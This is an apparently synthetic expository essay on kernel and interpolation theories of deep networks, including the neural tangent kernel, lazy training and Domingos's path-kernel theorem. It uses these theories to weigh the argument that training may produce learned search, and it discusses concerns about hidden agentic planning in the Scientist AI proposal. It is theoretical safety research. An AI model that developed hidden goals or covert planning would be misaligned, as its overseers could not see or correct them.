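# Kernel and interpolation views of deep networks as a reply to compression arguments for learned algorithms

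## The compression argument and the reply from kernels

According to kernel and interpolation views of deep learning, a trained neural network predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples and blending their answers. This bears on a dispute in AI safety, where some researchers argue that training favours short solutions, and that when the tasks are varied enough the shortest solution is a general procedure, possibly one that searches through options and picks the best. A network that predicts by similarity would seem to contain no such procedure, so if these views are right, the argument fails for the networks people build.

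### Networks, training and kernels

A neural network is a function f(x; w). The input x is a list of numbers that encodes an image, a sentence or a board position. The list w holds the parameters, or weights: adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that fix what the function does. Training starts from random weights and a set of examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ. A loss function L(w) adds up how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out which small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats:

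wₛ₊₁ = wₛ − ε ∇L(wₛ)

Here ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Researchers hold back some examples as test data to see how the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs are ones that this source would rarely or never produce. Much of the dispute is about these inputs, because a network that stores answers and a network that follows a rule can behave alike on all others.

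A kernel K(x, x′) takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they count as being. One common choice, the Gaussian kernel, returns 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

with one term for each training example. Training sets the weights aᵢ, and they do not change with the new input x. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) the formula appears as a direct comparison with examples already seen: the machine computes the similarity of the new input to every training input, then uses those similarities to weight the known answers.

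Suppose the training data are just two points, input 1 with answer 10 and input 3 with answer 20, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The weights that reproduce both answers are a₁ ≈ 7.4 and a₂ ≈ 19.0. At input 2 the machine returns about 16. At input 10 it returns practically zero, because nothing in the training data is similar. The rule 5x + 5 fits the same two points, and it gives 15 at input 2 and 55 at input 10. Between the examples the two predictors nearly agree, and far away they have nothing in common. (Another kernel would extrapolate in another way, and a good part of the dispute comes down to which kernel a network has.)

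### The argument from short solutions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the compression argument while asking when a trained network might itself be an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Since the definition depends on a network's internal mechanism, two networks with identical outputs could differ in whether they are optimizers. A network that meets the definition performs learned search, meaning that it generates options, evaluates them and selects among them while it runs.

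Training procedures tend to favour simple solutions, partly because of deliberate penalties on the weights and partly because the architecture makes simple functions easier to fit even without a penalty. Yet some tasks demand complicated behaviour, and a solution with a short description can produce it only by exploiting the structure of the task. A search algorithm does this very well because its description specifies how to look for a good answer without listing the answers.

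Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze, where the learner must output a path from start to finish. A route through 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits to write out turn by turn. A general path-finding program is short, and its length doesn't grow with the maze. The description length of a function is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it, and a learner under strong enough pressure to keep description length low might arrive at a program that solves every maze after training on only one. Go, chess and shogi are similar in that one compact strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across an enormous number of positions. Compression is unlikely to help when the data have no structure, as when someone trains a classifier on random noise.

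Variety strengthens the case, and the same paper has a toy model of why. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. A network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits to build, and whatever remains goes on tuning, spread over all N instances. Each instance then receives

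(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The search term escapes division by N because the network applies its whole search to whichever instance it faces. If a network without search costs nothing extra, search pays as soon as N exceeds f(x)/x. Ten bits of search that cost 200 bits to build would pay for themselves beyond twenty instances. But the model assumes that f(x) does not rise with N, and that tuning for one instance is useless for every other. Real tasks overlap a great deal, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves call many of their simplifications questionable.

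Some pressures also work against search. Search takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favours heuristics that training has computed in advance. In a plain feedforward network, each weight acts only once per input, so a ten-step loop needs ten separate copies of the step, and much of the saving in length disappears. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that brings no benefit until most of it is in place.

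The strength of the argument therefore depends on the learner. Hubinger and colleagues describe two extremes. A tabular model, which learns the output for each input independently, can never be an optimizer. A hypothetical learner that picks the program with the shortest source code could more plausibly arrive at an optimizer. They find it less clear how strongly realistic training selects for optimizers.

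On the kernel view, real networks are close to lookup tables. A kernel machine is something like a table that can also answer for inputs between its entries, using only those entries and a measure of similarity.

### Inputs too varied to store

A plain lookup table cannot handle a task whose inputs nobody could list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with such a task, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain observed data, and an inference machine, a neural network that takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X.

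Calculating that probability exactly is infeasible in general. To find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, one has to add up all the other ways the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose amortized inference. They would train a network once to map evidence directly to approximate probabilities, so that each query takes one quick pass instead of a new calculation. The world model can supply as many synthetic training examples as the available compute allows.

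No training budget comes close to covering the possible queries. If 100 yes-or-no statements completely describe a world, and each can appear in the evidence as true, appear as false, or be left out, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible bodies of evidence, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Almost every query is therefore new, and the network must respond sensibly to evidence that may not closely match any training example. The dispute is over whether it blends the answers to roughly similar queries or has learned a general method of weighing evidence.

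The rules of Go fit on one page of code, while strong play takes a comparatively large network. Bengio and colleagues suspect that, in general, describing how a world works takes far fewer bits than specifying the computation that answers questions about it. But the rules of Go plus an exhaustive search are also a very short program for perfect play, though one too slow to ever finish in practice. Pressure for short descriptions therefore conflicts with pressure for fast answers in an inference network, and the compression argument alone cannot settle what training produces.

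The kernel view would both help and hurt the proposal by Bengio and colleagues. They want no hidden agent in their system, and a network that only blends stored cases seems unlikely to develop one. They also have other reasons for optimism. Ten extra bits of agentic instructions in a theory cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and a network short of capacity would make worse predictions elsewhere if it used some of that capacity for hidden planning. (The length penalty applies to theories in the world model, not directly to the weights of the inference network, which are what the compression argument concerns.) But a network that blends stored cases would also be least reliable on strange, high-stakes queries, which a safety system most needs to get right. Bengio and colleagues plan to cover such cases with synthetic data, which helps only as far as the network generalizes from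 that data.

### What counts as a learned procedure

A learned procedure is a computation that training builds from small reusable steps, and that gives right answers on inputs unlike the training examples because it follows the rule of the task. The steps must be small because a single step that could read the whole input could be a lookup table. Standard models of computation all build complicated operations from pieces that each read very little. A logic gate reads two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time.

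The definition concerns mechanism as well as output. Over a finite set of sums, a table of stored answers and an algorithm for addition compute the same function, but only the algorithm is a procedure in this sense. Every network multiplies and adds in layers, whatever it has learned, so the layered architecture doesn't show that a network has learned a procedure. That depends on the computation that training has configured the layers to perform.

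Some researchers go much further and argue that deep learning in general is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which gives every program a prior probability that shrinks exponentially with its length, but no computer can carry it out. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts continuous weights using only local information. The program-synthesis hypothesis is that it still finds simple programs.

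The best evidence that networks learn algorithms comes from networks whose internals researchers have analyzed, such as a small one that learned an algorithm for modular addition, and an image classifier in which detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. Proponents admit that results this clean are very rare and that the clear cases might be exceptions. They guess that these networks are exceptional only in being easy to interpret, which may be true but is hard to check. The learned-algorithm view is also harder to state precisely than the kernel view, because nobody has yet settled what a program is in a space of continuous weights.

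### The reply in three premises

As an argument, the reply looks like this:

1. Trained networks are close to kernel machines.
2. Kernel machines are smooth, similarity-based predictors.
3. Such predictors hold no learned procedure.

If all of this is right, trained networks contain no learned procedure and therefore no learned search, regardless of what a learner biased toward short programs would have found. Kernel machines are also biased toward simple functions, but their measure of simplicity is the kernel norm, which differs from description length.

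No author found so far states the whole reply, so it is best treated as a composite. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, comes closest. He argues that gradient descent produces an approximate kernel machine regardless of architecture, and he describes a kernel machine as only storing its training examples and matching new queries against them. He thinks this helps explain why a network's performance can degrade quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, and he doubts the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations. His argument covers premises 1 and 2 and suggests premise 3, but he does not discuss description length or learned search.

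Premise 1 had reached alignment writing by 2021, by way of the lottery ticket hypothesis. In its popular form this is the idea that a large random network already contains useful subnetworks and that training picks out a winner. The revised picture moved the tickets somewhere else. Write w₀ for the initial parameters and Δw for the total change during training. If large networks barely move their parameters, the trained network is approximately

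f(x; w₀) + Δw · ∇f(x; w₀)

where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. Functions of this form make up the tangent space at initialization, and training would then do little more than select one of them that fits the data. This expression is linear in Δw, which is what links it to kernel machines: the inner product of the gradients at two inputs serves as the kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The picture came with an open admission of limited confidence, and its purpose was to say what training selects, with no claim that networks cannot search. It is also testable. One can solve directly for the best function in the tangent space and see whether it performs as well as ordinary training.

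Something like premise 3 also comes up in alignment discussions, usually as the remark that a network is a curve fitted to data, and nobody expects a fitted line to contain an agent. Even people sympathetic to this remark grant that functions are a very general class and that a function approximator could in principle implement an agent.

Whether two functions are "close", as premise 1 requires, depends on the inputs at which they are compared. With the two-point data, the kernel machine and the rule 5x + 5 differ by about 1 at input 2 and by 55 at input 10. A network could match a kernel machine on all the usual test data and still differ from it out-of-distribution, where evidence of a learned procedure would appear.

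Premise 3 has a worse problem. Let h be any procedure that returns a number, and define the valid kernel K(x, x′) = h(x)h(x′). Suppose a machine with this kernel is trained on a single example x₁ with the correct, nonzero answer h(x₁). Fitting the example exactly requires a₁ = 1/h(x₁), so the machine returns a₁h(x)h(x₁) = h(x) on every input. This kernel machine follows the rule everywhere because its kernel contains the procedure.

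So premise 3 cannot be true of kernel machines in general. It is much more plausible for a fixed kernel, because the architecture and initialization set that kernel before training, so it cannot contain a procedure learned from the data. A learned kernel changes with the data during training. If networks have learned kernels, premise 1 could be true and the compression argument could still hold.

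## How a very wide network becomes a kernel machine

For very wide networks, premise 1 is a theorem. A network's hidden layers are the rows of units between its input and its output, and a layer's width is the number of units in it. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the width of the hidden layers grows without limit, gradient descent ends up fitting a kernel machine whose kernel stays fixed throughout training. Premise 3 is most plausible for fixed kernels like this one. However, the proof depends on conditions, and ordinary training meets only some of them.

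### From gradient descent to a kernel

Take the squared-error loss

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

and make the steps of gradient descent so small that the parameters move smoothly in time t. Their velocity is minus the gradient of the loss:

dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w)

∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Each training example pushes the parameters in the direction that changes the network's output on that example fastest, in proportion to the current error on it.

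Each push also changes the output at other inputs. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt, which comes to

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)

with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs count as similar if changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction, so correcting an error at one input also shifts the output at the other in that direction.

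Nothing so far is an approximation. The equation holds for any differentiable network at every moment of training. But the gradients depend on w, so K changes as w changes, which makes it a learned kernel. (Domingos starts from this same equation and adds up the changing kernel over the whole of training, which is how he reaches a claim about every network.)

To get a fixed kernel, we also replace the network with its linear approximation around the initial parameters, f(x; w₀) + Δw · ∇f(x; w₀), which is the tangent-space expression from the lottery-ticket picture. This approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can be very nonlinear in x because ∇f(x; w₀) depends nonlinearly on x. While the approximation holds, the gradients keep their initial values, and so does K. It holds for any smooth network for a short time after training starts, and in the lazy regime it holds until training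 stops.

The rest is algebra. Let X stand for all the training inputs and y for all their answers, so that K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each of them. Write f₀ for the function the network computes before training. With K fixed, the training errors shrink exponentially, and the prediction at time t is

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X, X) t)) (y − f₀(X))

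where I is the identity matrix. As Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, point out, one can work out the whole course of training from this formula without running gradient descent at all. After long enough the exponential vanishes, leaving

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Apart from f₀, this is a kernel machine. Its weights aᵢ are the entries of K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), which don't depend on x. The f₀ terms come from the random start and average to zero over many random starts. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes what remains as the mean prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks trained for infinite time.

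### Two training points

Suppose there are two training inputs, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. Their answers are 1 and 0, and the network starts with f₀ = 0. So

K(X, X) = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and y = (1, 0)

To reproduce the answers, the weights must satisfy a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 1 and 0.5a₁ + a₂ = 0, which gives a₁ = 1.333 and a₂ = −0.667. The second weight is negative, even though the second answer is 0, because the first example raises the output at the second input by 0.667 and something has to cancel that. A test input with similarities 0.8 and 0.6 to the two training inputs gets the prediction

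0.8 × 1.333 − 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.667

The same prediction is also 0.667 times the first answer plus 0.267 times the second. These coefficients depend only on the similarities, so swapping the answers would leave them unchanged and make the prediction 0.267. Because a lazy network combines the answers it has seen using coefficients that don't depend on those answers, training has little room to build a procedure out of them.

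The kernel also decides what the network learns first. An eigenvector of K(X, X) is a pattern of errors across the training examples that shrinks without changing shape, and its eigenvalue is the speed at which it shrinks. In the example, the pattern (1, 1), where both outputs are equally far below their targets, has eigenvalue 1.5. The pattern (1, −1), where the outputs are off in opposite directions, has eigenvalue 0.5. The targets (1, 0) are half of one plus half of the other, so the outputs at the two training inputs are

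fₜ(x₁) = ½(1 − exp(−1.5t)) + ½(1 − exp(−0.5t))

fₜ(x₂) = ½(1 − exp(−1.5t)) − ½(1 − exp(−0.5t))

At t = 1 the network has learned 78% of what the two targets share but only 39% of how they differ, so its outputs are 0.59 and 0.19. The output at the second input started at the correct value of 0 and has moved away from it. It returns slowly because the error in the difference doesn't fall to 1% of its starting size until t = 9.2, compared with t = 3.1 for the shared part.

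Jacot and colleagues derive this ordering for squared error in general and compute it for a batch of 512 handwritten digit images. The largest three eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue had almost the same value for every image, so a lazy network would fit the overall average about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. With a Gaussian kernel, the patterns with small eigenvalues oscillate rapidly between nearby inputs. These patterns are often noise, which is one argument for stopping training early.

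The order of learning depends on the kernel and the inputs, not on description length. For example, answers that alternate between 1 and −1 along a line of inputs have a very short description, but a lazy network learns them late if neighbouring inputs are similar under the kernel.

### Why width freezes the hidden units

It isn't obvious that a network could fit its data without its hidden units changing. The simplest case has a single hidden layer of N units:

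f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ bⱼ σ(uⱼ · x)

Unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, uⱼ · x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to it. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Let each output weight bⱼ be +1 or −1 at random, and let training adjust only the incoming weights uⱼ.

Before training, the output is a sum of N contributions of size about 1/√N with random signs. Most of them cancel, and the total has a size of about 1 however large N is. The changes during training don't cancel, because gradient descent pushes every unit in whichever direction reduces the error. If each unit's value changes by δ, the output can change by as much as

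N × (1/√N) × δ = √N δ

Moving the output by 1 therefore requires each unit to change by only 1/√N, which is 0.1 with a hundred units and 0.001 with a million. As N goes to infinity, the change in each unit shrinks to zero even though the output still moves by 1.

The kernel stays fixed for the same reason, since it is an average over the units. For this network with ReLU units, it equals x · x′ multiplied by the share of units that are active on both inputs. *Neural Tangent Kernels* (Sutherland, 2024) shows that, with random normal initial weights, this share approaches (π − θ)/2π as the width grows, where θ is the angle between the inputs. Two inputs of length 1 then have similarity 1/2 if they are identical, 1/6 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles. (Doubling this kernel would give the table in the two-point example for inputs about 47 degrees apart.) The formula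 does not depend on the training answers. In Jacot and colleagues' general version, too, the limiting kernel depends only on the depth of the network, the choice of σ and the variance of the initial parameters.

Jacot and colleagues call the freezing of the hidden units somewhat counterintuitive, because people generally assume that hidden units learn good representations of the data. They add that the lower layers still take part in the learning. In a deep network the limiting kernel has one term for the last layer and another for all the layers below it, so a lazy network differs from one that trains only its last layer on top of random features. Still, each unit changes by a vanishing amount, and none comes to represent anything new.

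Networks of finite width follow the theory at least roughly. Jacot and colleagues compared the kernels of four-layer networks before and after 200 training steps. The kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained networks of various widths, each with three hidden layers, on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps. As the width N increased, the change in the kernel fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, faster than the 1/√N that the theory guarantees.

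Other guarantees improve slowly with width. Sutherland bounds the gap between the one-layer network and its straight-line approximation when the parameters move a given distance. If σ is smooth, the bound shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many units. For the ReLU, it shrinks like 1/N^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many. These are upper bounds, and the true gap may well be much smaller.

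Some people who teach this theory are blunt about its limits. Halverson presents the frozen kernel as a beautiful toy and invites his students to object that it cannot be the crux of deep learning if nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome. Zhao (2026) makes the milder point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining feature learning.

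### Large outputs have the same effect

Large width is only one way to produce lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiply a model's output by a constant α and divide the loss by α² to keep training speeds comparable. They show that when α is large, essentially any differentiable model trains lazily if its output starts close to zero. The model can have any width and doesn't have to be a neural network.

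A model with one parameter is enough to see why. Let the output be α(w + w²), start at w = 0, and let the target be 1. The slope of the output is α(1 + 2w), and the NTK is the square of the slope. If α = 1, training stops at w = 0.618, and the kernel has grown to five times its initial value. If α = 100, training stops at w = 0.0099, and the kernel has grown by 4%. With the larger α, w moves so little before the output reaches the target that the slope barely changes.

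The general result follows the same pattern. Over a fixed training time the parameters move a distance proportional to 1/α. The bending of the model contributes an error proportional to the square of that distance, 1/α², which the output scale then multiplies by α. So the gap between the outputs of the model and those of its straight-line approximation shrinks like 1/α. Chizat and colleagues also give a test that one can apply before training. With squared error, training is lazy if

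(initial distance from the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1, where curvature and slope describe how the output depends on the parameters at the start. For the one-parameter model this quantity is 2/α.

Width produces lazy training only because of the factor that normally comes with it. If the factor in front of the sum over hidden units is 1/N instead of 1/√N, changing each unit by δ changes the output by N × (1/N) × δ = δ, so every unit has to change substantially, however many there are. Chizat and colleagues prove that one-hidden-layer networks become lazy with increasing width if the factor shrinks more slowly than 1/N, while at exactly 1/N the limit is a different, fully nonlinear kind of training, which theorists call the mean-field limit. Whether an infinitely wide network is a fixed kernel machine therefore depends on how its builder normalized the output.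 This choice also affects performance. Chizat and colleagues' image classifiers lost accuracy when the output scale went up.

### What the result requires

Premise 1, with a fixed kernel, applies to a real network only as far as that network satisfies the conditions of the proof. Lee and colleagues report excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear approximations, but Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, say that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. The two reports are compatible because whether a network is lazy depends on its setup and training.

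Jacot and colleagues hold depth constant while the widths grow. In a network of finite width, departures from the kernel prediction depend on depth as well as width, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* also stresses. Sutherland notes that the guarantees for the linear approximation get worse as layers are added. If depth grows without limit at a fixed width, the network generically behaves chaotically. Practical networks are usually much wider than they are deep, so they come close to the setting Jacot and colleagues study. Lavie and colleagues see no convincing benefit in networks that are much deeper than they are wide.

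The final formula contains the inverse of K(X, X), which exists only if the network has at least as many parameters as there are training outputs to match and the gradients at different examples are linearly independent. Without the inverse, an exact fit is not guaranteed. Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazy model with too few parameters generally converges to a local minimum, and better parameters may exist farther from the starting point than lazy training reaches. Networks trained on small image datasets usually have enough parameters, but a language model that makes one pass through more tokens of text than it has parameters does not.

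Near-duplicates in the data also make laziness harder to achieve. If the two inputs in the example had similarity 0.99 instead of 0.5, the weights would be about 50 and −50, the slower pattern would take 50 times as long to learn, and the parameters would move about six times as far. The straight-line approximation stays accurate over this larger movement only if the network is wider or the output scale is larger.

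**Initialization.** The proof requires random initial weights whose variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the width of the layer below (or an explicit factor of 1/√N, which is equivalent at initialization). Practical training meets this condition by design. Chizat and colleagues remark that in large networks with more than two layers, independent weights with mean zero essentially have to follow this rule to keep the gradients from exploding or vanishing. The rule leaves the constant of proportionality free, so the weights can still be larger or smaller. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the initial weights multiplies the output by 32 and makes training lazier, provided that the initial output stays small. With much smaller weights, the hidden units have to change a lot during training, which changes the kernel too.

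Chizat's scaling argument works only if the initial output is small. Multiplying the output by α also multiplies any initial error, which can cancel the benefit of the larger scale. The random initial function f₀ also stays in the final prediction as noise. Theorists avoid this by subtracting the initial output, or by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight. Standard initialization does not include these fixes.

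With real gradient descent, each step multiplies an error pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ελ, where ε is the learning rate. The pattern shrinks only if ε is below 2/λ. In the two-point example, this limit is 2/1.5, or about 1.33. At ε = 1.5, the shared error would change sign and grow by 25% at every step. Lee and colleagues prove that below a threshold learning rate, a wide enough network stays within a distance proportional to 1/√N of its linear approximation throughout training.

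Modern networks often violate this condition. They train at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature of the loss hovers around 2/ε and the loss goes up and down from step to step while falling on average. In a lazy network with squared error, the largest curvature equals the largest eigenvalue of K(X, X), which never changes, so a network whose curvature climbs to the edge during training can't be lazy.

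The usual optimizer also departs from the theory. AdamW, a very common default for large models, rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The effective kernel then weights the parameters unequally, and the weights shift during training. This may matter less than the step size, since Lee and colleagues found that the agreement between networks and their linearized versions held across different optimization methods.

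Jacot and colleagues multiply the weights by 1/√N, which shrinks the gradients. Ordinary code instead scales the initial weights by this factor, so the gradients are larger. The kernel then grows with the width N, but the linear approximation still holds if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The usual parametrization therefore allows lazy training but doesn't guarantee it.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a newer scheme that deliberately rules out lazy training. It adjusts initial weights, learning rates and the output factor so that activations, gradients and parameter updates in every layer keep a constant size as the network gets wider. Its purpose is to let developers tune the settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. One adjustment divides the output by the width, much like the 1/N factor that Chizat and colleagues found to prevent lazy training.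 Hidden units then keep changing at every width, so making the network wider does not bring it closer to a fixed kernel.

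## Whether every network trained by gradient descent is a kernel machine

The results on wide networks establish premise 1 only under certain conditions, which μP is designed to break. Domingos's theorem assumes nothing about width, initialization or output scale, and it covers networks whose kernel changes completely during training. If it is correct as stated, premise 1 holds for every network trained by gradient descent, including those that use μP.

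### Adding up the training path

The theorem starts from the same equation as the wide-network result, before anyone assumes that the kernel stays fixed. Write Kₜ for the NTK at time t. To cover other losses besides squared error, replace the current error on example i with L′ᵢ(t), the derivative of the loss on that example with respect to the network's output. Adding up the changes in the output over the whole of training gives the trained network:

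f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) L′ᵢ(t) dt

To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel integrated along the path that the parameters took:

P(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by P(x, xᵢ) then gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ)

with aᵢ = −∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) L′ᵢ(t) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Each aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by how similar x and xᵢ were at each moment. The result is exact for infinitely small steps. For finite steps, *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version with an error term proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes.

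### The coefficients depend on the input

The flaw in Domingos's formula is that the coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input x. In a kernel machine, they must be the same for every input.

Suppose training has two steps, each of length 1, and the output on one training point is too low, with a loss derivative of −1 at step one and −0.1 at step two. Test input u has similarity 1 to that point at step one and 0 at step two, while test input v has similarity 0 and then 1. The path kernel sums similarity over the steps, so it equals 1 for both inputs. But the training point raises the output by 1 at u and by only 0.1 at v, so its coefficient would have to be 1 for u and 0.1 for v. A kernel machine uses the same coefficient for every input. For a third input with similarity 1 and then −1, no coefficient works, because the path kernel is 0 but the training point raises the output by 0.9.

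This matters because any function g can be written in this form if the coefficients can vary freely with x. When the kernel is never zero, choosing a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) gives g(x) = a₁(x)K(x, x₁).

In his lecture slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on x, but answers that they do so only through kernels. That is true, and it rules out arbitrary coefficients, because the output can depend on x only through x's initial output and the history of its similarities to the training examples. But that history has one number per example per training step, whereas a kernel machine uses one number per example. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues remark in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Popular accounts often overlook this problem.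 *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), a blog post, describes each coefficient as an average weighted by similarity to x and still concludes that the result has exactly the form of a kernel machine.

Domingos also suggests moving the loss derivative into the kernel and setting every coefficient to −1. This makes the coefficients constant, but the new function isn't a kernel because it isn't symmetric. It weights each pair of inputs by the loss derivatives of only one of them. Suppose training points A and B are similar only at step one, with similarity 1, and their loss derivatives at that step have sizes 1 and 0.5. The similarity of B to A is then 1, while the similarity of A to B is 0.5. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) raises the same objection to a related repair by Chen and colleagues, which requires each loss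 derivative to keep its sign throughout training. Without symmetry there is no kernel norm, so the usual theory of which functions are simple for a kernel machine no longer applies.

### Exact versions

The integrated formula describes a sum of kernel machines, one for each moment of training. Courtois and colleagues observe that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, though the network itself is not.

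Bell and colleagues turn this into an exact result for finite steps. During one step of gradient descent the parameters move in a straight line, in a direction that the training gradients at the start of the step determine. The gradient at a test input keeps changing along that line, so they average it over the line and compare the average with the training gradients at the start. Summed over N steps, this gives the trained network exactly, as an ensemble of N kernel machines. (The untrained network must give the same output on every input, which they arrange by setting the final layer's weights to zero.)

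The ensemble reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant during training. With squared error they don't, because the errors shrink as the network learns. But most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class. If we treat log p as the network's output, the loss is minus the output, and its derivative is always −1. However, the kernel then includes the shrinking error. With two classes, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score, so once p reaches 99% for an example, the raw score's gradient is multiplied by 0.01. This time the error enters the kernel symmetrically, since the gradients for both inputs have such a factor.

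So premise 1 is exactly true of some ordinary finite classifiers, with a learned kernel, but not of every network. Training usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Bell and colleagues note that their exact sum extends to this case, but an example's coefficient is zero at every step whose batch omits it. The coefficients are therefore no longer constant, so the reduction to a single kernel machine doesn't follow from their theorem.

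Domingos's integral is more robust than his claim about kernel machines. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the integral to training on random batches, where it gives the average prediction up to an error proportional to the learning rate. *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, Guo and He, 2026) gives a version for Adam, a close relative of AdamW, with an error proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Both papers describe prediction as interpolation or retrieval of stored training information and keep the integral over training.

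### Does the theorem limit extrapolation?

Courtois and colleagues tested whether a network learns the right algorithm for a task when its architecture can implement it. The task was to fill in a shape given its outline. One algorithm for this scans each row from left to right and tracks whether it has crossed an odd or even number of outline pixels. An image network trained on 10,000 shapes reached 99.8% overlap with the correct answers and filled in some difficult new shapes perfectly. On a more complicated shape, the overlap fell to 51%, so the network hadn't learned the algorithm.

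They then reduced the problem to single rows of 128 pixels and built an architecture that could run the algorithm in small steps. For two bits u and v,

max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and two ReLU units compute it. Repeating this on pairs, then on pairs of the results, gives the parity of 128 bits in seven rounds. Two channels (parallel sets of units) per layer are enough to hold the solution. With fewer than eight, training never found it unless it started very close to a solution that the researchers had worked out by hand. With eight or more, it did. A network trained on rows with 10 outline pixels had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20.

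This success was fragile. Widening the filter in one layer stopped training from converging. With more layers, the network converged to a different solution, with an error of about 10⁻³ on rows like its training data and 10⁻² on rows with 20 outline pixels. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos's view that a network learns only by similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate.

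There is indeed no guarantee, but the theorem doesn't explain the failures. Its derivation never mentions the task or whether the network solves it, so it applies equally to networks that extrapolate and networks that don't. Widening a filter changed the outcome without changing anything the theorem depends on. The narrow networks point to a different explanation, since they could hold the solution and training could settle on it from nearby, but not from a random start. (Strictly, the theorem needs smooth units, and ReLUs have a corner at zero. In a simpler version of the task, with smooth units and plain gradient descent, a network trained on 1,024 examples got all 2,016 possible inputs right.)

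Morel and colleagues present further cases as extrapolation failures. After training on the digits 0 to 4, a network's gradients did not separate the digits 5 to 9 into distinct clusters. This is weak evidence against learned procedures, because nothing in the training data indicated that a 7 and a 9 belong to different classes. In another test, a classifier trained on handwritten digits got 77 of 100 printed digits right, which is far above chance but well short of having learned what a digit is.

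The theorem does limit where a network can extrapolate. If the gradient at x is orthogonal to the gradient at every training example throughout training, the output at x stays at its random starting value. The network can therefore extrapolate to x only if its kernel connects x to at least one training example. But the kernel compares gradients, and Domingos's own example of a sine wave shows that inputs far apart can have similar gradients.

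### When the similarity comes from a procedure

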